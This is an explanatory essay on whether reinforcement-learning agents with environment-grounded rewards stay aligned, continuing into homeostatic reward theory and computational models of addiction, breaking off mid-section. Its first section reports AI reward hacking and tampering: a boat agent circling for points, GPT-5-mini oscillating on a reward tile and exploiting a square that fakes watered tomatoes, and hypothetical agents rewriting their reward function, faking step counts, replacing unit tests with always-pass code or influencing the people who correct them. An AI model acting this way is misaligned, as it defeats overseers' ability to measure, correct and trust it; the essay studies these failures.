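# Can Agents with Rewards Grounded in the Environment Stay Aligned with Human Intentions?

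## What a grounded reward is and how it can miss what people want

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a number, called the reward. Researchers call the program the agent and use "environment" for everything it acts on. The method has produced programs that match or beat the best human players at backgammon, Go and poker, and developers now use it to train language models to reason through math and coding problems. In a game, the reward can be based on who wins. For most tasks people want a machine to do, such as keeping them healthy or teaching them Spanish, someone has to choose what the reward measures.

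A grounded reward is a reward computed from measured consequences in the environment, such as a user's resting heart rate over a month, the mark in a Spanish exam, or a company's profit. David Silver and Richard Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) proposes that future agents learn mainly from grounded rewards, while a small amount of human feedback adjusts the mix of measurements. Other researchers doubt that such agents would keep doing what people intend. Much of the disagreement depends on details of how these agents learn.

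### How the agent learns

One of Silver and Sutton's examples is a health assistant that reads a user's wearable tracker. It observes last night's sleep, the resting heart rate, the day's steps and whatever the user types. Its possible actions are recommending a local gym, recommending a health podcast, or sending no message. Once a day, a reward function scores what happened by comparing sleep, heart rate and steps with the user's usual figures and adding up the differences. The score is positive if the day was better than usual and negative if it was worse.

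The agent tries to increase the total over time, and designers usually make later rewards count for less. They do this with a discount factor, written γ (gamma), between 0 and 1. The quantity the agent tries to maximise is then the discounted sum

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward on the first day after the action, R₂ the reward on the second day, and so on. Suppose γ is 0.9. The user follows the advice to go to the gym, sleeps badly that night because everything aches, and then improves, so that the rewards are −1, 2 and 3, with nothing after that. The sum is −1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.23. The podcast brings a pleasant evening worth 1 and no further effect, so its sum is 1. The gym is the better advice. With γ at 0 only the first day would count, and the podcast would win.

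γ also determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. At 0.9, with one step a day, a reward thirty days off keeps about 5 percent of its weight. An assistant looking after someone's health for years needs a γ much closer to 1. At 0.999, a reward a year away still keeps about 70 percent. Silver and Sutton want agents with horizons of months or years, which is part of their proposal's appeal, though critics also see it as part of the danger.

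The agent cannot wait a year to find out whether Monday's advice was good. It therefore keeps a value function, a learned estimate of the discounted sum of reward it can expect from any given situation, and corrects the estimate as it goes. The correction uses the prediction error:

δ = R + γV(next) − V(now)

Here V(now) is the estimate before the step, R is the reward that follows, and V(next) is the estimate for the new situation. Suppose the agent estimated Monday's value at 2. On Tuesday the reward is −1, but the user now has a gym membership and has been once, and the agent estimates the value of that situation at 4. The prediction error is −1 + 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 0.6, so things went better than the agent expected, even though Tuesday's reward was negative. If the agent corrects its estimate by half the error, Monday's value rises from 2 to 2.3. The true value in this example was 3.23, and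 repeated small corrections move the estimate towards it.

An agent can also learn a model of the world, which predicts what will follow each action, including the user's heart rate, sleep and next messages. It can then plan by comparing the weeks the model predicts after "gym" and after "podcast" before it sends anything. The reward function scores only events that have already happened, so the agent has to rank untried plans by learned predictions, using the value function for the distant part of each plan.

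### Where rewards come from

Developers have three main sources of reward for an agent like this. The most familiar is human prejudgement, in which a person rates an action before anyone knows its consequences. For example, an expert reads the assistant's advice and marks it as good, or picks the better of two answers. Much of the training that made chatbots polite and helpful used this method. Silver and Sutton object that an agent trained this way cannot discover strategies that its raters don't appreciate.

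Rewards can also come from automatic checks, which don't need a person to look at each answer. A program can verify a mathematical proof line by line, or run an agent's code against unit tests, which check that a function gives the right output for a given input. How reliable these checks are depends on the task. A formal proof that passes the checker is valid, but code that passes its tests may still fail on inputs the tests don't cover.

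Grounded rewards measure the consequences of an agent's actions, and people can supply those measurements. Silver and Sutton count a user's report of whether a cake tasted good, how tired a workout left her, or how bad a headache is as grounded, but they don't count an expert's rating of the cake recipe. The user's report is one of the effects of the agent's recipe, because somebody baked the cake and she ate it. The expert's rating would have been the same if nobody had baked it. An expert who tasted the cake before rating it would also be supplying a grounded reward, but it would measure the expert's pleasure rather than the user's.

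The distinction is sound, but grounding a reward in consequences guarantees less than it may seem to, because someone must still choose which consequences to measure, when to measure them, and who measures them. For example, a polite guest may praise a dry cake, and a guest who rates the cake at the table can't report a stomach ache that starts at midnight.

People answer those questions, even when a machine does the measuring. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) traced the rewards of several celebrated systems and found human decisions behind all of them. The reward for Go is simple, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. Yet the rule sets for Go disagree in rare cases about who has won, and the developers had to pick one that a computer could score. For the video game Dota 2, the developers added up many signals from the game, weighted by their own opinion of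 what mattered. Training took about ten times as long when they rewarded only winning and losing. Engineers at Sony who trained a driver for the racing game Gran Turismo began by rewarding progress round the track. The agent learned to follow a fast opponent and collect its reward without the risk of overtaking, so the engineers added a reward for passing. They had measured progress exactly, but they found out by watching the agent that they had chosen the wrong thing to measure.

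### From the intention to the number

Intentions, proxies, reward functions and reward signals are easy to confuse. Suppose the health assistant's user wants to be fit enough to climb the stairs to her flat without stopping. No sensor can measure this intention directly, so the designers choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it, such as how much she walks. They turn the proxy into a reward function that gives one point for every thousand steps in a day. The agent then receives the reward signal, a number that has passed through a tracker, a phone and a server.

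Errors can enter at each stage. Walking may be the wrong proxy, because she has a bad knee and should be swimming. The reward function may measure walking poorly, since it counts a thousand steps around the house the same as a thousand steps uphill. The reward signal may differ from the reward function, for example if the tracker counts a bumpy bus ride as walking or the phone uploads Tuesday's data twice. One stage can also work perfectly while another fails, as when the tracker accurately counts steps that are damaging her knee.

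Grounding helps most when a rater is wrong about what the advice will do. If experts wrongly think an exercise is harmless, measuring the knee can reveal the harm. But grounding doesn't ensure that the designers measure the knee.

### Gaming, misgeneralization and tampering

These gaps matter more because agents learn by trial and error. An agent tries many actions and keeps those that earn reward, including those rewarded by mistake. Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on the reward function in a way its designers did not intend. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. The agent instead found a lagoon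 where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles, timing its turns to hit them each time they came back. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

Ten years later, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on a miniature boat race. The boat moves on a grid and collects reward on arrow tiles, while a hidden score measures how well it does what the designers intended. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto one arrow tile and back off, and continued after noting in its reasoning that it was oscillating. This is a weaker example of gaming than the lagoon because the loop did poorly even on the visible reward. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.43, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove proper laps and averaged 24.07. The paper's training runs are stronger evidence.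 When the researchers trained smaller models directly on the visible reward in these test worlds, that reward rose, but the hidden score failed to improve and sometimes fell.

Goal misgeneralization is a different failure, and a better reward function does not necessarily prevent it. The agent learns a goal that matches the reward in training but departs from it in new situations. In one published experiment, researchers trained an agent on a platform game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent still ran competently to the end and ignored the coin unless it happened to bump into it. The reward function was correct, but reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned identical rewards throughout training, so the agent could not tell from its experience which one was being rewarded.

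In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) connects this with planning. He points out that training makes the value function approximate the reward function, but the two can diverge in situations unlike those of training. An agent good at inventing new plans will meet such situations constantly. The reward function corrects the value function after the plan has run, which is soon enough only when the mistake is minor, such as missing a coin.

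Reward tampering means changing the sensor, the reward function or the reward signal instead of the thing being measured. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function, usually a program running on a nearby computer, from tampering with the information that program receives about the world. One example of tampering with the program uses a real bug in some versions of Super Mario, which lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could in principle use the bug to set its own score. In a hypothetical case closer to the health assistant, an agent receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, with a reward function that always returns the maximum.

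Tampering with information already happens on a very small scale. In another of Çağatan and Zhao's test worlds, the agent must water tomatoes, and one square of the grid makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 in visible reward there but 3.41 on the hidden score.

Writers draw the boundary between gaming and tampering in different places. Byrnes imagines a fitness agent that straps the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, and he calls this specification gaming. He says the same of a coding agent that replaces its unit tests with a line that always passes. Under the definition above, both are tampering, because the agent interferes with the measuring apparatus. The boat in the lagoon did not tamper, because it really hit the targets and left the apparatus alone.

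Everitt and colleagues also give two conditions for tampering to be useful to an agent: the agent must be able to cause it, and it must raise the reward the agent receives. A Go program cannot tamper with its scorekeeper by placing stones, but an agent with grounded rewards acts in the same world that holds its sensors, so the first condition is much easier to meet. Even an assistant that can only send messages could suggest that the user wear the tracker on the hand she gestures with.

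### The question

Nobody in the debate claims that designers will write the right reward function on the first attempt. Silver and Sutton expect people to notice misalignment and correct the reward function step by step, though they say this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. Byrnes expects the corrections to fail once agents plan well enough to anticipate them.

The positions differ on three points. The first is whether a trained agent comes to pursue the reward signal, the thing the signal measures, or something else that correlated with both during training. The second is whether correction arrives before serious harm, since people can object to a consequence only after it has begun to show. The third is whether the agent can influence the people who correct it, whose satisfaction and distress are among the things it measures and can change.

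## How the body derives reward from its needs

Animals also learn from rewards computed from measurements, and many of those measurements come from inside their own bodies. Some cells in a mouse's brain respond to the concentration of its blood, and others respond to hormones that reflect its stores of fat and sugar. The body keeps such quantities within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis. The level at which it holds a quantity is the setpoint, which for human body temperature is about 37°C.

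Reinforcement learning explains how an agent learns to collect more reward, but it takes the reward function as given. Psychologists have sometimes defined reward as whatever an animal seeks and then said that animals seek things because they are rewarding, which is circular. Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory, proposed in 1943, avoids this circularity. In his theory, needs such as hunger and thirst produce a state of drive, and an outcome is rewarding if it reduces the drive. The theory dominated research on motivation in the 1940s and 1950s and then lost favour. Hull could not explain why animals eat, drink and shiver before they need to, and food injected into the bloodstream does not seem to reward them.

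In *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), the neuroscientists Keramati and Gutkin turned Hull's idea into a reward function that a learning algorithm can use. They developed it further in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014).

### From a need to a reward

The theory begins with the internal state, H, a list of the body's regulated quantities at one moment, such as glucose, water and temperature. A second list, H*, gives the setpoint for each. The drive, D, measures how far apart the two lists are:

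D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

D is calculated by raising the gap between each quantity's setpoint and current level to the power n, adding the results, and taking the m-th root. If n and m are both 2, D is the straight-line distance from the current levels to the setpoints. Keramati and Gutkin make n larger than m, and m larger than 1.

A meal or a drink shifts the state by some amount K. The reward is the drive before minus the drive after:

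r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose energy is the only regulated quantity, n is 4 and m is 2, so that the drive is the gap squared. The setpoint is 10 and the animal's energy is at 4, which makes the gap 6 and the drive 36. A meal of 3 units raises its energy to 7, leaving a gap of 3 and a drive of 9, so the reward is 36 − 9 = 27. A second meal of the same size closes the gap and gives a reward of 9. A third raises its energy to 13, past the setpoint, and the drive rises from 0 to 9, so the reward is −9.

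Satiation therefore follows from the formula without a separate rule. A reward of one point for every thousand steps, like the health assistant's in the previous section, has no such turning point. The fortieth thousand steps of the day earn as much as the first thousand, even if the user can barely walk by then.

The exponents determine how quickly a need becomes urgent. If n equalled m, the drive would be the gap itself, and 3 units of food would earn a reward of 3 whether the animal was starving or slightly hungry. When n is larger than m, the drive grows faster than the gap, so the same food earns more when the animal is hungrier. Consistent with this, when experimenters keep raising the number of lever presses needed to get a pellet, hungrier rats hold out longer before they give up. The same curvature makes the animal cautious. At state 4, a certain meal of 3 units earns 27, while a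 coin toss between 6 units and nothing earns 36 or 0, an average of 18.

When m is larger than 1, the needs compete. If the animal is also 6 units short of water, its first meal gives a reward of about 13.8, down from 27 when only food was missing, because most of the discomfort remains after eating. Similarly, severe thirst impairs what real animals learn about food, and hunger suppresses their sexual behaviour.

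These agreements are weaker evidence than they seem, because Keramati and Gutkin chose the exponents to produce these patterns. Their prediction that reward rises with the size of a meal and then falls could more easily prove false. Earlier models multiplied meal size by the animal's hunger, so a bigger meal always gave more reward. In the new formula, an animal in state 4 gets a reward of 36 from a single meal of 6 units, 27 from one of 9, and −45 from one of 15.

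Recordings from the brain support the more basic claim that need scales reward. Certain midbrain neurons release the chemical dopamine in short bursts, and many neuroscientists think these bursts carry the prediction error that updates the value function. The review *Parallels and Overlap* (2018) describes rats that released a modest amount of dopamine for a sugar pellet when well fed and significantly more when on restricted food. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) gave mice a task with separate cues for food and water. When they artificially switched on neurons that promote hunger, dopamine neurons responded more to the food cues but not to the water cues, so hunger doesn't simply excite the whole system. The formula also implies that extra hunger makes water worth less, but this result doesn't show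 that, because the response to the water cues would have had to shrink.

In both sets of experiments, researchers also produced the effect of hunger in animals that were not short of food. Infusing the hunger hormone ghrelin into the brains of well-fed rats raised their dopamine response, just as food restriction had. Artificial hunger raised the mice's response to food cues above the level that natural hunger produced. Reward evidently depends on the brain's estimate of the body's needs, and a false estimate can change reward as much as a real shortage.

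### Why collecting this reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin's central result is that an animal maximising its discounted sum of these rewards also minimises its discounted deviation from the setpoint. The proof takes a few lines. Call the drive at the start D₀ and the drives after each step D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, until the animal reaches its setpoint and the drive is zero. The discounted sum of rewards is

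(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

D₁ appears in it twice, as −D₁ and one step later as +γD₁, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. The same happens to every later drive. Collecting the terms gives

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The second bracket is the discounted sum of deviations. The animal cannot change D₀, its starting point, so it can increase the total reward only by reducing that sum.

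We can check this with the hungry animal at state 4, using γ = 0.9. If it eats two meals immediately, its total discounted reward is 27 + 0.9 × 9 = 35.1. If it waits one step before eating them, the total is 0 + 0.9 × 27 + 0.81 × 9 = 31.59. The second total is lower because the animal eats the same food but stays hungry longer.

The proof works only if future rewards are discounted. If γ is 1, the factor (1 − γ) is zero and the total reward is the starting drive minus the final drive, whatever happened in between. An animal that went straight to its setpoint would get the same total reward as one that nearly froze on the way.

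Discounting also keeps an animal from gaining reward by making itself needy and then relieving the need. Suppose a sated animal starves until its drive rises from 0 to 9 and then eats its way back. It loses 9 and gains 9 one step later, so with a discount factor of 0.9 its total reward is −9 + 0.9 × 9 = −0.9. Starving for longer only delays the gain further. If the reward function rewarded recovery without penalizing decline, the animal would gain by starving itself, and a health assistant rewarded in that way could gain by letting its user deteriorate first.

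The margin shrinks as the agent becomes more patient. At a γ of 0.999, the agent loses only 0.009 by taking the same detour, and a learner with slightly wrong value estimates could easily overlook a loss that small.

One referee of the 2014 paper, in a report published by eLife, pointed out that Keramati and Gutkin had assumed much of the theorem's result when they defined drive as distance from the setpoint. The criticism is fair, because the proof shows that two descriptions of behaviour coincide under a certain definition of reward, and only experiments can show whether brains use that definition. Keramati and Gutkin had also offered the result as an explanation of why animals discount the future at all. A referee thought it much more plausible that animals discount because the future is uncertain, and Keramati and Gutkin withdrew their claim to have the only explanation.

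The formula has held up well mathematically. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, relate it to reward shaping, a technique in which designers add a bonus for progress that cancels out over time and so leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Here the underlying reward is a small penalty at every step for being away from the setpoint, and the bonus rewards each improvement immediately. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives a general theorem about agents that carry a running stock of some quantity. Applying the theorem to homeostasis yields exactly Keramati and Gutkin's reward.

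The theory also explains behaviour that Hull could not. In one experiment on rats, a distinctive cue preceded a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop was marked on the first day but gradually disappeared over eight days as the rats learned to warm themselves in advance. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal.

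Warming a body that is already at its setpoint increases the drive, so on Hull's theory it should be unrewarding. It can still raise the discounted sum of rewards if the body is about to cool. Suppose the cue precedes a drop of 2 degrees, after which the temperature returns to normal, and the drive is again the square of the gap from the setpoint. An animal that does nothing receives 0, then −4, then 4, a discounted sum of −0.36 when γ is 0.9. An animal that first warms itself by 1 degree receives −1, then 0 as it goes from one degree too warm to one degree too cold, then 1, a discounted sum of −0.19. Keramati and Gutkin show that for γ close to 1 the best response is to cancel half the expected drop in advance.

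This kind of learning requires experience, which can be fatal. A referee objected that an animal whose temperature reaches 45°C never gets the chance to learn from it. Keramati and Gutkin replied by simulating an agent that knew nothing at the outset, started 30 units from its setpoint and moved one unit at a time. In a million moves it never went more than 40 units from the setpoint. It usually turned back by chance before getting far, and each outward step taught it that moving in that direction was punishing. This result is reassuring only for dangers that build up gradually, and not for those that can kill at once, such as a mouthful of poison.

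### Taste as a fast estimate

As it stands, the formula delivers reward too late. Water takes about ten minutes to start reaching a mouse's blood in significant amounts, and the nutrients in a meal can take hours. By then the animal has done many other things, and a learning system would struggle to work out which action caused the reward. Dopamine neurons, however, respond to unexpected food as soon as the animal tastes it.

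Keramati and Gutkin therefore suppose that the brain uses taste, smell and texture to estimate what a mouthful will do. If K̂ is the estimate of K, the reward at the moment of eating is

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

The body's actual state still changes by K. Animals could have acquired the estimate through evolution, through learning, or both.

McFarland's 1969 experiment separates reward from the relief of thirst. Thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for water, which they drank normally. The experimenter then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. For some animals the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and for others it delivered the same amount through a tube into the stomach. Both groups gradually stopped pecking the green key. The animals that got water by mouth switched to the yellow key, pecked it more and more, and then slowed down as their thirst went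 away. The animals that got water in the stomach never switched to the yellow key, although it would have relieved their thirst equally well.

In Keramati and Gutkin's account, water put directly into the stomach has a K because it reduces the animal's need. It has no K̂ because the brain receives nothing at the moment of the peck from which to compute a reward. What the animals sensed in the mouth determined how eagerly they worked, but they stopped after the same total amount of water had reached the body, however the experimenter divided it between mouth and stomach.

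Taste is thus a quick proxy that usually, but not always, matches what the body needs. When reward is estimated from taste, the proof that seeking reward keeps the body stable holds only if the estimate is right on average. The next section covers what happens when it isn't.

### How the gut and the blood correct the estimate

An estimate stays accurate only if something corrects it, and over the past decade or so neuroscientists have found several signals from further down the digestive tract that could correct it. In *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020) offered mice two bottles, one of glucose and one of artificial sweetener, at strengths the mice found about equally attractive. The mice drank from both at first, but within two days they were drinking almost entirely from the glucose bottle. Mice that lacked the receptor for sweet taste made the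 same switch, so they must have learned it from something that happened after they swallowed.

The team traced the signal from the intestine to a group of neurons in the brainstem. It travels along the vagus nerve, which connects the gut and other organs to the brain. Sugar placed directly in the gut activated these neurons, but sweetener did not, and cutting the nerve eliminated the response. When the researchers silenced the neurons, the mice still chose either sweet drink over water, but without the gut signal to correct the estimate from taste, they no longer came to prefer sugar to sweetener. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* (2022) found that fat delivered to the stomach activates the same region of the brainstem.

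Tan and colleagues found that the gut's sugar sensor recognises a particular molecule rather than measuring calories. When they replaced glucose with a near-copy that the body cannot burn, mice developed a strong preference for that too. Fructose does contain usable energy, yet it neither activated the glucose-sensing nerve cells nor created a preference. In nature, the molecule that the sensor recognises nearly always brings energy with it, so its presence is a proxy for energy, though a more reliable one than taste.

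A later check, made after the body absorbs sugar, seems to track more closely whether the body can use it. In *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing* (2018), mice much preferred flavours paired with stomach infusions of glucose to flavours paired with infusions of a copy the body cannot use. Glucose infused into the vein that runs from the intestine to the liver also raised dopamine in the brain's reward circuits, but the copy did not.

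Experiments on thirst provide the clearest evidence that a late signal can retrain an early one. In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states* (Grove, Gray et al., 2022), thirsty mice drank for five minutes while the researchers recorded from individual dopamine neurons. About 22 percent of the neurons became active as the mice licked. Roughly ten minutes after drinking began, when the bottle was gone, a second wave of activity started in 39 percent of the neurons. This wave tracked the blood becoming more dilute. Water infused into the stomach produced the same delayed wave, but a salty drink that dehydrates mice did not.

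Grove and colleagues then tested whether the mice could learn from rehydration alone. They offered two flavoured drinks, and each lick triggered an infusion into the stomach, of water for one flavour and salt solution for the other. Only one drink therefore relieved thirst, and the mice couldn't taste which. After three days of training they strongly preferred the flavour that came with water. In another version the mice could drink for only ten minutes, and the researchers silenced the dopamine neurons after removing the bottle. Those mice learned no preference, even though their dopamine neurons had worked normally while they drank.

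Grove and colleagues' mice tasted a flavour that they could associate with the delayed signal, which explains why their result differs from that of the animals that would not peck for water in the stomach. Grove and colleagues note that other attempts to train animals to work for stomach fluids alone have also failed. Rehydration seems to be poor at rewarding an action directly but good at revising what a taste is worth, which is how one would expect K̂ to learn from K.

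The theory does not fit these results perfectly. The mice had drunk plain water all their lives, so its effects should hardly have surprised them. A pure prediction error should therefore have been close to zero, but the second wave was large. Perhaps mice cannot time an event ten minutes away precisely enough to expect it, or perhaps the wave carries something other than a prediction error. The theory also produces a single number, whereas Grove and colleagues found that dopamine was released in different parts of the brain as water or food passed from mouth to gut to blood.

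Researchers also disagree about how much of the correction travels through the vagus nerve. The review *Learning of food preferences* (2021) describes several studies in which animals still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after surgeons had cut the nerve below the diaphragm. But Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues (2025) showed in *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication* that glucose in the intestine activates the frontal cortex through the nerve and dopamine.

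*The gut-brain vagal axis governs mesolimbic dopamine dynamics and reward events* (Onimus, Arrivet and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the vagus nerve was cut in mice, dopamine no longer rose when rich food was put in the stomach. These mice pressed a lever about as often as normal mice when one press delivered food, but less often when food required more presses. They also failed to develop the usual liking for a place where they had been given cocaine, or for one with a running wheel, though neither reward provides nutrients. So the nerve may set the general responsiveness of the dopamine system as well as carry nutrient signals, in which case cutting it doesn't test the effect of those signals alone. Blood also carries information about nutrients, so the body probably doesn't rely on a single route.

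Nearly all of this work is on rodents. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* (2026), a review of the human evidence, accepts that sweetness and calories can be separate rewards in laboratory animals but finds that this does not establish what determines children's food choices.

### Where the theory fits poorly

Much animal behavior meets no obvious physiological need. A well-fed rat explores a new cage, and parents of many species go hungry to feed their young. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that bodily stability is only a means to reproduction, and that their theory covers only rewards tied to a regulatory system. They name social rewards and novelty as unsolved cases and advise caution in applying the theory to money.

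The homeostatic theory can explain some curiosity, because an animal that has found water must still explore to find food. Exploration for its own sake needs an additional reward. Yoshida and colleagues accept this and regard rewards for novelty as a complement to the homeostatic reward.

The prospects are better for explaining why company is rewarding. Yoshida and colleagues cite 2025 work by Liu and others on circuits in the hypothalamus, a brain region that also regulates hunger and temperature. These circuits may signal an animal's social state to the dopamine system much as others signal thirst, so that isolation would create a need that company reduces. Yoshida and colleagues also mention a proposal that people treat financial goals as setpoints, which is a much looser use of the term. A physiologist can find the setpoint for temperature by cooling an animal and watching its body resist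 the change. If the only evidence for a financial setpoint is that someone keeps earning until she reaches it, using the setpoint to explain her earning is nearly as circular as the explanation Hull set out to replace.

Even for food and warmth, some scientists doubt that fixed setpoints exist. One of the 2014 referees called the distance from a setpoint a "convenient fiction". Supporters of allostasis, a theory of predictive regulation associated with the neuroscientist Peter Sterling, hold that the body anticipates demands and adjusts its targets to meet them. In their view, the anticipated demand drives behaviour directly, so no separate reward is needed. Others argue that a stable weight or temperature is merely a settling point, where opposing influences balance without any target, much as a lake's level holds steady when inflow matches outflow.

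Keramati and Gutkin reply that a settling point can be redescribed as a setpoint, with drive lowest where the system comes to rest. This may be mathematically correct, but the theory then explains less, because a setpoint defined as wherever the body ends up cannot explain why the body ends up there.

Keramati and Gutkin's dispute with allostasis is more substantive, because experiments could settle it. They interpret allostasis as the view that anticipatory responses are reflexes, such as shivering at a cue that predicts cold. Their own theory implies that an animal could also learn an arbitrary action for the same purpose, such as pressing a lever for warmth before the cold arrives.

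Some apparent shifts of the setpoint may be temporary deviations from a fixed one. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of an infection that disturbs the immune system. A higher temperature helps the body restore its immune signals, so an agent regulating both quantities may let its temperature rise for a while to reduce the total deviation over time. Fever would then occur without a change in either setpoint. This explanation won't cover every case, and Keramati and Gutkin themselves suggest dropping the assumption that setpoints are fixed, since a setpoint that moved with experience could help explain drug tolerance.

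## How addiction breaks the link between reward and need

An animal that seeks reward stays healthy only as long as reward follows its needs. Researchers have described three ways this link can fail. The brain can wrongly estimate what a food or drink will do for the body. A drug or an electric current can act directly on the neurons that carry the prediction error, so the brain learns as if something had gone better than expected when nothing had. And the setpoint can move, which gives the animal a need it did not have before. One drug can act in more than one of these ways, and theories of cocaine addiction differ mainly in which one they treat as most important.

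### A wrong estimate

Saccharin tastes sweet but provides no energy, so in the homeostatic formula the brain's estimate K̂ is positive while the real effect K is zero. The hungry animal of the previous section, with its energy at 4 and its setpoint at 10, earned a reward of 27 from a meal of 3 units. If a sweet taste leads its brain to expect 3 units, the first drink of saccharin also earns 27. The animal's energy is still 4 afterwards, so every later drink earns 27 as well.

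With γ at 0.9, the two real meals that fill the animal are worth 35.1 in total, while an endless supply of saccharin is worth 27 / (1 − 0.9) = 270. An animal that maximised its reward and never revised its estimate would therefore drink saccharin until it starved.

Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017) accept in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* that an animal judging by taste and smell may get the estimate wrong. Learning limits the effect of such errors. If each drink of saccharin halved the estimate, the rewards would fall from 27 to 15.75, then 8.44, and so on towards zero. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, the mice that abandoned artificial sweetener for glucose within two days behaved roughly as if this were happening.

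The correction seems incomplete, though. In experiments described below, rats keep pressing levers for water sweetened with saccharin, although it provides no energy. Perhaps sweetness is itself a reward, or perhaps the brain only partly revises the value of a taste when nothing better is available. The formula still limits this failure, because once the animal has eaten real food and reached its setpoint, a drink that seems to contain 3 units of energy gives a reward of −9.

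### Driving the learning signal directly

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a lever to send a current through an electrode in certain parts of their brains. People given the same opportunity also stimulated themselves. The neuroscientist David Redish notes in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021) that both animals and people would pass up many other rewards for the current. People could also describe how it felt, and in studies from the early 1960s the stimulation they sought most was not always what they found most pleasant.

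Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson later found a similar split in rats, whose faces show whether they like a taste. Interfering with dopamine changed how strongly a reward reinforced the rats' behaviour but not their expressions of pleasure. Interfering with the brain's opioid signals did change those expressions. So a signal can make an animal repeat an action without making the result more enjoyable, as one would expect if dopamine carries a prediction error.

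An electrode excites any cells near it. Researchers can now target dopamine neurons in mice by making these neurons sensitive to light and letting the mice switch on the light themselves. *The transition to compulsion in addiction* (Lüscher, Robbins and Everitt, 2020) reviews these experiments. Mice stimulate themselves vigorously, and about half continue when every third lever press also brings a mild electric shock. The stimulation delivers no food, water or drug, so the behaviour cannot be meeting a bodily need in the ordinary sense. This is strong evidence that activity in dopamine neurons can sustain a behaviour by itself.

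Most addictive drugs raise dopamine too, by different routes. Cocaine stops neurons from taking it back up after they have released it, and nicotine excites the dopamine neurons directly. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), worked out what this would do to an agent that learns from prediction errors. Normally the error shrinks as the agent learns to expect a reward, and when the expectation is right the error is zero and learning stops. Redish supposed that a drug adds a surge of dopamine, D, that no expectation can cancel. In the notation used earlier, and leaving aside how Redish handles delays, the prediction error becomes

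δ = max(R + γV(next) − V(now) + D, D)

where "max" means the larger of the two quantities. With D at 0, a reward that is exactly as good as expected still gives an error of zero. With D above 0, the error can never fall below D.

Suppose a food and a drug each give a reward of 10, neither is followed by anything of value, the drug's D is 2, and the agent corrects its estimate by half the error each time.

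| Occasion | Error, food | Value of food afterwards | Error, drug | Value of drug afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 8.75 | 3 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 9.38 | 2 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 9.69 | 2 | 12.5 |

The value of the food settles at 10, but the value of the drug rises by 1 with each dose after the third, without limit. After thirteen doses, the agent values the drug at 20.5, which is more than it would value a natural reward twice as large as the one the drug provides. After a hundred doses, it values the drug at 107.5.

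The drug's value grows without limit in the model because the "max" keeps the error from dropping below D, however high the expectation climbs. If the drug only added 2 to every error, its value would settle at 12, where 10 − 12 + 2 = 0, and the agent would treat it as a slightly better food.

This small change explains how someone could go from casual use to addiction without any change in the drug's effect on dopamine, because experience alone raises the drug's value. In Redish's simulations, a large enough alternative reward still competes with the drug, but less well as use continues. A rising price also deters the agent less from drugs than from natural rewards. Redish suggested that this might explain why programmes that give people vouchers for staying off drugs are only partly effective.

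Redish called it "highly unlikely" that the brain's values grow without limit. In another version of the simulation, each dose reduced the effect of dopamine by 1 percent, which leaves about 37 percent of the effect after a hundred doses. The values then stayed finite, and the agent behaved in much the same way.

A worse problem is that the floor under the error prevents punishment that comes with a dose from lowering the agent's estimate of the drug's value. Suppose a shock worth −30 arrives with the fifth dose. The first quantity inside the brackets is then 10 − 30 − 11.5 + 2 = −29.5, but the second is still 2, so the estimate goes up. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (2013) objects that earlier models of this kind make immediate punishment ineffective even when drug use has just begun. But animals become insensitive to harmful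 consequences only after prolonged use.

### Testing whether learning can cancel the signal

Redish's most distinctive prediction was that blocking should fail with cocaine. In blocking, a rat first learns that a tone means food. The experimenter then presents the tone and a light together, again followed by food. The rat learns little about the light because the tone already predicted the food, leaving no error to learn from. If cocaine always produces an error, a rat given cocaine instead of food should learn about the light as well.

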